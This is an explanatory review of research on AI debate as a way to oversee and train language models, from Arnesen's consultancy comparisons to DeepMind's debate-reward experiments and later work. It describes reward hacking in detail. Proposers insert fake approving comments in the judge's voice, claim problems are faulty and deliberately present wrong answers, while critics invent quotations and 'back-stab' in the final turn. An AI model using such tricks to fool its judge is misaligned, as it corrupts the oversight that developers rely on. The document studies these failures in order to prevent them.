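Comparing single with ensembled consultancy isolates the benefit of hearing a case for each answer. Suppose a judge assigns the right answer a 70% probability after hearing a consultant argue for it, but only 40% after hearing a consultant argue for the wrong answer. In single consultancy, this judge is right only when it hears the honest consultant. Ensembled consultancy averages the two verdicts, which gives the right answer (0.70 + 0.40)/2, or 55%, so the question is answered correctly. Averaging cancels the judge's tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, and a stronger case on one side can then decide the result.

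Double consultancy adds three points. It uses the same speeches as ensembled consultancy, but a quotation that seems convincing alone may look weak beside a better one.

The final two points, from double consultancy to debate, are harder to interpret because two things change at once. Debaters can read and answer each other's first speeches, and they have also trained in front of a judge that saw an opponent's speeches beside theirs. Arnesen and colleagues separated these two changes by training new models for a single turn, so that neither speaker could reply to the other. One-turn debate and one-turn double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the speakers trained.

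Debate and consultancy started level, but in the second half of training, every debate checkpoint led to more accurate verdicts than every consultancy checkpoint. The difference was significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent can therefore produce more useful speeches even when the speaker never sees the opponent's words. In the main experiment, debate's advantage over double consultancy was also larger on hard questions (3.7 points) than on easy ones (0.3 points).

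How large debate's advantage is depends on the purpose of the comparison. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for a training method. Their example is a judge that simply believes whatever answer a model chooses to give. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on school mathematics, this judge would be right more than 90% of the time, yet it provides no oversight at all. What matters for training is whether a model earns more by arguing for the truth. They measure this as

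log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the judge's confidence in the right answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is its confidence in the wrong answer after a model has argued for that. In the invented case above, these are 0.70 and 0.60. The difference is about 0.15, so honesty pays slightly better.

This measure is positive on exactly the questions that ensembled consultancy gets right, because both depend on whether p(true) is larger than p(false). By this standard, the fair figure for consultancy as a source of reward is 72%, five points below debate. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' own small test on 100 mathematics questions, debate gave the strongest incentive for honesty, and consultancy did worse than a judge that heard no arguments.

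### More quotation and more repetition

The fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the transcript-only model did. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though results varied so much that this difference was barely significant. In the final version, 98% of the material consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first, although they were prompted for something new.

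Arnesen and colleagues suggest that low-effort tactics work less well when a debater has an opponent. An assertion without evidence looks weaker when the judge can compare it with a speech full of verified quotations. A consultant has no opponent, so repeating a claim may be enough to persuade the judge. If repetition works equally well for right and wrong answers, rewarding it can't make the judge more accurate.

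They also tested whether the trained models would persuade a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o. The win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across the debate checkpoints and 0.51 across the consultant checkpoints. The consultants had apparently learned what appealed to one judge, whereas the debaters' methods worked on both.

Both judges came from the same developer, so they may share weaknesses, and a tactic that exploits both would raise the correlation as much as good evidence would. The correlation also measures persuasion rather than accuracy. But together with the rise in quotation, it supports the simple explanation that the four-point gain came from debaters learning to show the judge more of the story. This would also explain why Radhakrishnan's debaters, who won more without quoting more, produced no clear gain.

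### Why the replies made no difference

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work through refutation, but the judge in this experiment was as accurate after one turn as after two. Either the debaters did not refute each other usefully, or the judge could not use their refutations.

The published debate about the travelling family suggests that both may be true. In the replies, one side dismisses the plan to build a community as "the family's reproductive strategy", and the other calls the grandfather's remark about money a personal grievance. These are claims about what a passage means in context, and the judge can't see that context.

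Two turns also leave little room for replies to narrow the dispute to something the judge can verify, which was their purpose in the 2018 proposal. A useful reply here would have quoted a passage in which the family explains why it left home, but a debater that knows of such a passage can quote it in its opening speech. When the evidence consists of quotations, debaters may be able to say in the first turn most of what they could add in a rebuttal.

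An 8-billion-parameter model may also be poor at refutation, and its training did not target that skill, since both turns earned the same kind of reward. But other experiments make it less likely that this setup alone explains the result. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used stronger debaters and a judge that could see the whole question, and they also found no significant effect from the number of turns. They point out that the original theory predicts a benefit from extra turns only on harder problems than theirs.

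These results are only partly reassuring. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters had two rounds of training and had only just begun to use more evidence. The researchers say that stronger models might still find strategies that confuse the judge, such as the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, still lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem for debate training.

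### Transcripts as reading material for a weaker model

A transcript can also help a model to label data. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debates this way in a setting where a weak model supervises a stronger one. Normally, researchers train a small model on correct labels, let it label new examples, and train a large model on those imperfect labels. The large model often ends up more accurate than its supervisor because it already knows a good deal about the task. The usual measure is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

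(student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

Lang and colleagues added a debate to each example. Two copies of the large model, Qwen-14B, argued over three turns about whether a proposed answer was correct. The researchers then trained the small model, Qwen-7B, to predict the correct label from the question, the answer and the transcript. Four such models, each with a different set of debates, labelled new examples, and the researchers trained Qwen-14B on the average of their labels. The table shows accuracy on two tests of general knowledge and reading (SciQ and BoolQ), one of common sense (CosmosQA), and one of predicting which reply people preferred (AnthropicHH).

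| Model and source of labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak supervisor without debates | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, ordinary weak labels | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Student, one supervisor with debates | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Student, four supervisors sharing the same debates | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
| Student, four supervisors with different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
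| Student, correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

On SciQ, the full method gained 2.6 of a possible 3.4 points, or 76%, compared with 44% for ordinary weak labels. The improvements were smaller than the percentages suggest, between 0.6 and 1.1 points. On AnthropicHH, the reported improvement from 35% to 70% means very little, because even a student trained on correct labels scored about the same as random guessing.

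A single debate per example added only 0.2 points on three of the tests and nothing on the fourth. Most of the benefit came from averaging over four different debates, which required twelve speeches from the large model per example. Lang and colleagues did not compare this with an ensemble of four weak models trained without debates. When they replaced the debates with single consultancy, the student scored about the same as with ordinary labels, but they acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline.

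One published transcript suggests why a single debate adds so little. The question is what lifts large masses of scrap iron, and the proposed answer is electromagnets. The debater opposing this answer says that electromagnets can hold such loads but are not strong enough to lift them. The other debater calls this argument flawed and repeats that electromagnets do lift magnetic materials, without offering new evidence. Lang and colleagues present the exchange as an example of a lie that is easy to refute, but a reader who didn't already know the answer would learn little from it. Debates longer than three turns lowered accuracy, apparently because Qwen-14B lost track of the transcript and its instructions.

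*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) used an earlier version of the idea, giving the weak model only the two sides' explanations from the last round. This keeps the text short, as DEBATunE's final statements do, and still lets the weak model compare both sides.

### Transcripts in later training methods

Recent systems rarely rely on imitation alone. *InspireDebate* (2025) first uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write out its reasoning as well as its argument, then applies DPO. It chooses the better response in each pair by its score on several criteria, rather than by who won the debate. The training therefore rewards argument quality as an automatic evaluator defines it, and a speech can count as better without persuading any judge.

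In *SAD*, GPT-4.1 judged the DPO version of Qwen3 8B better than the supervised fine-tuned version on persuasiveness, relevance, coherence and smoothness. The same held for Llama 3.1 8B. This agrees with MACA's results on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on speeches of mixed quality trains a model to imitate the poor ones too, while DPO trains it on pairs that mark the worse of two speeches.

Another option is to choose the transcripts more carefully. *Beyond Risk Cues* (November 2026) fine-tunes both debaters and judge on debates about whether a video is a scam. For each training video, a model with no special training reads several candidate debates, and the method keeps one of those that came closest to convincing it of the wrong label. The debater learns from both sides of that debate, so it practises both making a misleading case and answering one. The debater's prompt says which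 side to defend, but not whether that side is right.

The judge in that study needs to train on debates that resemble the ones it will judge in use. A debater may argue about a video it has trained on in ways it could not with a new one. The researchers therefore split the training videos in half, train one debater on each half, and have each debater produce debates about the other half. The judge trains on these debates and on others written by a teacher model. For a quarter of the videos, it also trains on examples with no transcript, so that it can still reach a verdict from the video alone.

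## Google DeepMind's use of debate as a training reward

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking. They used the weaker model as the judge and measured the proposer's accuracy, whereas Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters with the more capable model as the judge and measured whether its verdicts improved. On competition mathematics, the critic largely prevented reward hacking, provided that it had to keep its critiques short.

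The method is meant for work that no program can check, though mathematics was a convenient test. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues give the example of a coding agent, which should write maintainable code and should not alter its tests to pass them. People are too slow to read attempts that run to millions of tokens, so the team expects developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. The team also worries that a model rewarded for getting round its user's intentions could generalise the habit and come to act as if the ends justify the means.

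### One model in both roles

The model being trained was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and the team held out half of them for validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon passed it.

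In each debate, the proposer reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. Kenton and colleagues sample eight verdicts, and the proposer's reward r is the share that judge the answer right. The critic receives 1 − r. The game is constant-sum because the two rewards always add up to 1. Subtracting a half from each would make them add up to zero without changing anyone's best strategy.

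The proposer chooses its own answer, so it never has to defend one it would not have given. The critic has less freedom, because its reward always goes up when the judge rejects the solution, even though one version of its prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions.

The proposer and critic share the same parameters, and each training batch contains examples of both roles. For each problem, the program picks one turn of the debate at random. If it picks the critique, the model writes one solution and then several critiques of it. Suppose it writes three critiques, and the proposer keeps six of the eight votes against the first, four against the second and one against the third. The critiques earn rewards of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.875, so training favours the third. Because all three attack the same solution, the differences in reward reflect the critiques and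 not how easy the solution was to attack. If the program picks the solution, the model writes several solutions and one critique of each.

A critique that exceeds its word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess. The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. The private reasoning doesn't count towards the limit, so the critic can work through the whole problem before writing its three or four sentences.

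After training, as in the 2018 proposal, users would see only the proposer's first answer.

### Where the 45% comes from

Kenton and colleagues also trained the same starting model in two other ways. In the one-player version, the judge reads the solution and votes without seeing a critique. This is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the RLAIF in the paper's title. In the other version, a program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Developers wouldn't have an answer key for the tasks debate is meant for, so this version serves as a rough ceiling on performance.

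| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Replacing the judge with an answer key was worth 4.67 points, and adding a critic was worth 2.11. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

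This percentage is much less certain than the accuracies it comes from. Debate would have recovered 66% of the gap if the true peak with an answer key were at the lower end of its interval, and 23% if the true peak with debate were at the lower end of its own. The intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the 99.87% probability they give for debate having the higher peak too high. The peak with an answer key also comes from a single run.

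The judge solved 66.7% of the problems. Even without a critic, a model trained on the judge's verdicts solved six percentage points more, and adding the critic raised that margin to eight.

### Why holding the peak matters more

With the judge alone, accuracy on the validation problems peaked early and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Accuracy rose more slowly with debate but held steady from about 40% of the way through training.

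A developer without an answer key sees only the reward. If a developer trains a model to summarise long contracts against a judge, the reward might climb from the first day to the tenth even though the summaries were best on the third. The developer couldn't tell this from the reward curve, and by stopping on the tenth day would release a worse model that appeared to be better. Kenton and colleagues found the 72.6% peak by checking answers throughout training. Without a key, a developer could stop at that peak only by luck, whereas almost any late stopping point in the debate runs would have given close to 74.7%. Debate's practical advantage is therefore larger than the two-point difference between these scores.

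Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, to a quarter. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer. The proposer had therefore changed less than the one-player model after the same number of steps, and a model that changes more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The three one-player runs differed only in their random seeds, so none of them shows how long the peak would have lasted at the lower rate. Slower training can't easily explain the higher peak, though, or why accuracy levelled off instead of climbing further and then falling.

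The team also checked whether the proposer and critic had stopped learning, since the win rate could stay steady while both kept adapting to each other. They played each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The proposer improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%. After that, neither showed consistent progress, and the team saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had worried about, in which honest agents forget how to catch a liar.

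### How the judge lost its reliability

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A hypothetical example with 100 solutions, of which 70 are right at both points, shows why this score is more informative than the number of correct verdicts.

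| | Early in training | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 72% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The judge is right 72% of the time, compared with 70% if it accepted every answer. The model also now learns little from the reward, because right and wrong answers receive similar scores. Early on, right answers average 0.90 and wrong ones 0.30, but later the averages are 0.99 and 0.90.

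In the real one-player runs, the coefficient fell steadily. The model learned to write in a confident, authoritative tone, to rely on shortcuts, and sometimes to claim that the problem was faulty. Its most common trick was to add comments to the solution in the voice of the judge or the absent critic, approving its own work. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and often just repeated the model's steps.

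In one published example, a boss drops nine numbered letters onto a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The model reasoned that any of the first seven letters might still be on the pile, assumed that letter 9 always comes next, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch too, or may type it after some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up gives

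Σ C(7, k) (k + 2) = 704

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters out of seven. The model followed its wrong answer with imagined remarks from a critic who could find no flaw and a judge who found the logic easy to follow. The real judge repeated the assumption about letter 9 and accepted the answer. A real critic would have needed only one sentence to ask when letter 9 arrives.

Hacking also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the team trained on a fifth of the data, the model with an answer key improved faster on the training problems but did worse on the validation problems. Using less data affected the one-player model's reward much less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model could learn to hack from a small number of exploitable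 problems in a training set and then do the same on the rest.

### What the critic changed

The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was present. Late in training, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty, but it no longer impersonated the judge. The judge kept working through the solution step by step.

One published problem asks for the smallest possible product of two expressions that must add up to 8. The proposer calculated a lower limit for one of them, assumed that the expression could reach it, and answered about 15.86. The critic correctly replied, in under 100 words, that no positive numbers produce that value. The true minimum is about 15.97, which is close enough that a judge skimming a fluent derivation might well have accepted the proposer's answer.

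But critics also learned to quibble. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps that the proposer really had skipped. Others were about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These occasionally won a few votes but seldom a majority. In another published debate, about logarithms in a geometric sequence, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the complaint.

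The "Honest Broker" prompt did not change this. Critics given a second prompt, which told them to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that it was right, ended up behaving the same way because the reward was the same. Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about a critic that lies. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they discard the critic after training anyway.

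The comparison is reasonable as long as the judge can discount the attorney. Every false objection that succeeds reduces the reward for a correct solution, and if this happens often, the proposer has less incentive to be correct.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long texts. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

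This is the reverse of the one-player failure. If the judge accepts nearly everything or rejects nearly everything, right and wrong answers earn almost the same reward (close to 1 or close to 0, respectively), so the proposer can't learn mathematics from it. Debate helps only while the contest is balanced enough for the verdict to depend on the solution.

The rules favor the critic because it reads the finished solution and chooses where to attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection. In the two-turn version the critic also has the last word, which Carro and colleagues had found to be a considerable advantage. A word limit offsets the critic's advantage, and all three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game without harming the proposer's accuracy.

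Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads to hacking by the critic by default, unless a rule restrains it. A parallel experiment by another group also found that critics learned to exploit the judge, on problems that the group's model could mostly solve before training.

A word limit is a crude rule because it restricts honest critics as much as dishonest ones. A critic can explain the mistake about letter 9 in one sentence, but may need a page to explain an error that depends on how two parts of a long proof interact. The limit could therefore prevent critics from exposing the mistakes that a weak judge is least likely to find. This didn't matter much in this experiment because the problems were short, but it could matter more for longer documents such as contracts and research papers.

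### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To test the method's limits, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on what the players wrote. They compared the one-player version, the usual debate, and a longer debate in which the proposer answers the critique.

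The one-player model hacked this judge very quickly. The usual debate led to a more reliable judge and a more accurate proposer, and adding a rebuttal improved both further. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as in the usual debate with the full-strength judge. A rebuttal had not helped the full-strength judge in earlier tests, presumably because it could already check a critique itself.

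The debates themselves were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid criticisms almost always concerned copying errors. The proposer's rebuttals were similar in tone, with capital letters and accusations. Still, when there was a rebuttal, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics, and the first solutions were better. A rebuttal that exposes an invented quotation may help the judge even if its tone is no better than the critic's.

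In one published case, the critic named no error but urged the judge to look closely at the proposer's calculus. The paper presents this as a bluff, but the second of the two prompts instructs the critic to do this when it can't find a mistake. The proposer rightly replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

### Players with instructions to mislead

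In another test, the prompt told the proposer to deceive the judge by solving the problem correctly in private, planning a subtle mistake, and presenting a wrong answer convincingly. At first the model obeyed, though not very skilfully. Some solutions jumped to an answer that their working did not support, and one included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started far below its usual level.

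Training then removed the instruction's effect. The one-player version and the debate each rose to about the same peak accuracy as it had reached with the normal prompt, and the solutions became indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Debate still had higher peak accuracy and a more reliable judge than the one-player version.

In experiments with the weakened judge, the team also told the critic to mislead it by attacking right answers and defending wrong ones. The critic learned to invent arithmetic errors, which the judge often accepted as real. The judge's verdicts were worse than in a debate with normal prompts, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same.

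Kenton and colleagues think that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. They acknowledge that this makes the test mild. The prompt asked for deception, but the reward did not favour it, so the model lost no reward by ignoring the prompt. A model that had learned a dishonest aim in earlier training might keep it, perhaps through exploration hacking, which Buhl and colleagues fear most.

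### Remedies that failed

The team tried several cheaper ways to protect the judge.

- Pairwise comparison showed the judge two solutions to the same problem, with a reward of 1 for the one it preferred and 0 for the other. The model hacked the judge faster than in the one-player version.
- A step-by-step format made the model write numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the model spent effort on the format that it would otherwise have spent on the problem.
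- A frozen critic, a model that did not learn during training, did no better than having no critic. The same was true of debates that could end in a draw.

Pairwise comparison failed even though Arnesen and colleagues had found that judges benefit from reading a case for each answer. The judge here also read two texts, but both came from the same model, which had no incentive to use one to expose errors in the other. Both might even give the same wrong answer, leaving the judge to pick the better-written one. The frozen critic did attack the solutions, but it couldn't adapt when the proposer found something it missed. The critic seems to need both an incentive to find errors and the chance to adapt as the proposer changes. Most of these experiments were preliminary, so a better-tuned version of one might work better.

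### What holds the accuracy down

Training with debate ended about two and a half points below training with the answer key, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. One of their experiments suggests that the judge is part of the reason. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. So the model can often recognise a wrong solution and still fail to persuade the judge. The judge may change its initial verdict too rarely, or its votes may vary too much for the critic to learn from them.

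The rules also make the judge's task harder than in the 2018 proposal, where one successful attack settles the debate. Here the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Even after a valid objection, the judge has to work out the answer for itself. In the debate about the smallest product, the judge agreed with the critic early on but then wrote pages of attempts to solve the problem. It never found the true minimum, though its verdict was right. A task in which any serious flaw counts as a failure would suit debate better.

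Checking only final answers also doesn't measure the quality of the solutions, so a model could reach the right number by bad reasoning and still count as a success. The same is true of training with an answer key. Competition problems have clearly right or wrong answers, and a critic can often point to a line and show that it fails. A critic has no such line to point to when the question is whether a summary is fair or a research plan is sensible, and a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is only plausible.

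Training with debate also takes more computation, because the model needs more steps to reach its peak performance and every solution needs a critique. What the model learns as critic may also interfere with what it learns as proposer. Giving each role its own parameters would avoid this but double the memory needed. The paper does not compare debate with a one-player version that uses the same amount of computation, for example by giving the judge more computation per verdict.

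### Work since August 2026

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The training data and the learning algorithm are proprietary, so outsiders could repeat the design only with other models and problems.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) is a later study that examines the claim that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang trained two small Qwen models on school-level word problems against eight judges, with no critic. The results for the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, show how much the judge matters.

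| Judge | Accuracy before and after 150 steps | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33%, 9% | 68%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33%, 25% | 57%, 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33%, 33% | 47%, 58% |

None of the judges clearly improved either model's accuracy. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by about five points when the reward came from an answer key, so the problem was with its judges. Even the best judge in the table accepted a solution in which that model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

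The severity of the hacking depended more on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training than on the gap between judge and model. A 3B judge supervising the smaller model had a larger lead over the model it supervised than a 7B judge supervising the larger one, yet it was fooled 2.6 times sooner. Wang can't formally separate the two explanations with only twelve combinations, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the model in training. The faster hacking in DeepMind's test with the weakened judge fits either explanation, because switching off a judge's reasoning makes it a worse judge and also widens the gap. If the judge's own ability matters more, developers could get some of debate's benefit by using a better judge.

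*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* provides new evidence on whether debate helps model judges outside mathematics. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Panels of three to seven model judges did not help significantly, which suggests that sampling more verdicts, as the DeepMind team did, mainly removes noise and leaves shared errors in place. However, these debaters had not been trained to debate, and in the DeepMind experiment the main benefit appeared only as training went on.

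Other recent methods change the part of training that a model can hack. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), introduced in October, trains the judge alongside the model. It reports that some tasks needed a judge much larger than the model in training, the opposite of the situation debate is meant to handle. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) has one model answer a question, oppose its own answer and then answer again, with an answer key providing the reward. The opposing turn has no separate reward or training, so the opponent can't learn to bluff. The paper warns that the model can easily dismiss a weak opponent and learns to give in to an overpowering one, a problem of balance similar to the one the word limits addressed.

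Kenton and colleagues plan to move on to tasks without an answer key and to reduce hacking in the later turns. To measure success on those tasks, they suggest training with small models and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, which plays no part in the training, in place of correct answers. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but a trick that fools both judges would look like an improvement.

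## What the critic adds, and when it misleads the judge

DeepMind's critic improved the proposer only under a word limit. Other experiments from 2026 vary parts of that design separately, including how strong the critic is, who speaks last, and whether the critic has to object.

### A better proposer and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The short version of the debate ended after the critic replied to the solution. The long version added an answer from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. For comparison, the team also trained a proposer with no critic, a setup they call consultancy, and another with an answer key.

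The proposer became more accurate in all four cases. The answer key worked best and consultancy worst, with both debates in between. In the long debate, however, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, calling it incomplete or inadequate as a proof whether or not it was. In the long version, it learned to say first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab" strategy. They saw the same trend develop more slowly with a stronger judge, a copy of the Qwen model. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, and all four kinds of training gave similar accuracy.

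The proposer can improve while the judge gets worse because training compares solutions with one another. For each problem, the program ran eight debates and subtracted the average proposer reward from each proposer's reward. Training therefore favours a solution that earns more than the average, even if the judge usually rejects it.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
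| Right solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 5% |
| Average reward | 0.65 | 0.175 |
| Training signal for a right solution | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Training signal for a wrong solution | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Correct verdicts | 75% | 62.5% |

Late in training, the judge rejects most of the right solutions, but it accepts them six times as often as wrong ones. Its signal is half as strong by then, but it still favors right solutions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, argues more generally that the judge's accuracy doesn't have to rise as long as its signal is informative on average.

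The proposer would stop learning if the critic won almost every debate, as in DeepMind's early runs without a word limit. Wells and colleagues budgeted for about 100 steps per run, which may have been too few to reach that point. A developer without an answer key would also struggle to tell the two situations apart, because the proposer's reward falls in both.

The accuracy results are weak evidence that debate beats consultancy, because they come from a single random seed and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. The critic's behaviour is easier to believe, because it appeared with both judges and follows from the rules, which reward the critic whenever the judge rejects a solution and don't penalise false objections.

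### Why DeepMind's critic did less harm

DeepMind's model still had a lot of mathematics to learn, but Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most MATH problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of Qwen's improvement on MATH may therefore have come from learning to finish within the limit, as probably happened in MACA's experiments with consensus debate. Even a poor judge can reward that skill, because an unfinished solution is easy to spot.

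The judges also differed in that DeepMind's could solve most of its problems alone. When DeepMind used a weakened judge, that judge often believed the critic's bluffs, and the results were closer to what Wells and colleagues found.

The third difference is critique length. DeepMind allowed at most 150 words, while 768 tokens is enough for several hundred. Nobody has varied the three differences separately, so their relative importance is unknown, but DeepMind's runs without a length limit failed, which suggests that length matters a lot.

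Wells and colleagues suggest two changes to the rules. The critic could lose a lot of reward when the proposer shows that an objection is baseless, or both sides could make their final statements at the same time. They had not tested either change, and they worry that each might only lead to a subtler trick. They expect less from better prompts, because prompts mainly affect where training starts, while the rewards and the order of turns affect where it ends. DeepMind's "Honest Broker" prompt, which the critic learned to ignore, supports this view.

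### Choosing the best speech instead of training

Reinforcement learning changes both players at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N instead. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was right, and the proposer's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes". Each problem took over 52,000 calls and cost about $500, twice what Wells and colleagues estimated for a whole training run. But once the texts exist, researchers can make either player stronger or weaker without generating anything new.

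The texts form a tree, with solutions as branches and critiques as smaller branches. Here is an invented tree with three solutions and two critiques of each.

| Solution | Score without a critique | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average of the two | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (right) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
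| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

To strengthen the proposer, the method draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. The solution ranked r, counting from the lowest score, is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With three draws from three solutions, best-of-N picks the top-ranked one 70% of the time, the middle one 26% and the bottom one 4%. Without a critic, B ranks first and the right solution second. Going from one draw to three then raises the average score from 0.65 to 0.79 but lowers the chance of picking the right solution from 33% to 26%, which is over-optimization, the best-of-N version of reward hacking.

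An ordinary critic picks a critique at random, so each solution's score is its average across critiques. A now ranks first, and the chance of choosing it rises to 70%. A critic that always uses its strongest critique lowers B's score further, but the chance stays at 70% because A already ranked first.

A stronger critic would matter if critiques rarely raised the decisive objection. Suppose only one in ten critiques finds the flaw in B. B's average is then 0.69, above A's again. A critic that samples ten critiques and uses the strongest would find the flaw about two times in three, which would bring B's expected score well below A's.

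### The critic helped, but strengthening it did not

Arcadia Alignment tested this on 28 problems of three kinds: programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They chose problems that Sonnet solved in 5% to 60% of attempts.

Without a critic, selecting solutions for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on the programming tasks and raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic reduced over-optimization on programming and Lean, where the judge approved fewer solutions and the selected ones were correct more often. Using the strongest of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference on programming, Lean or the puzzles.

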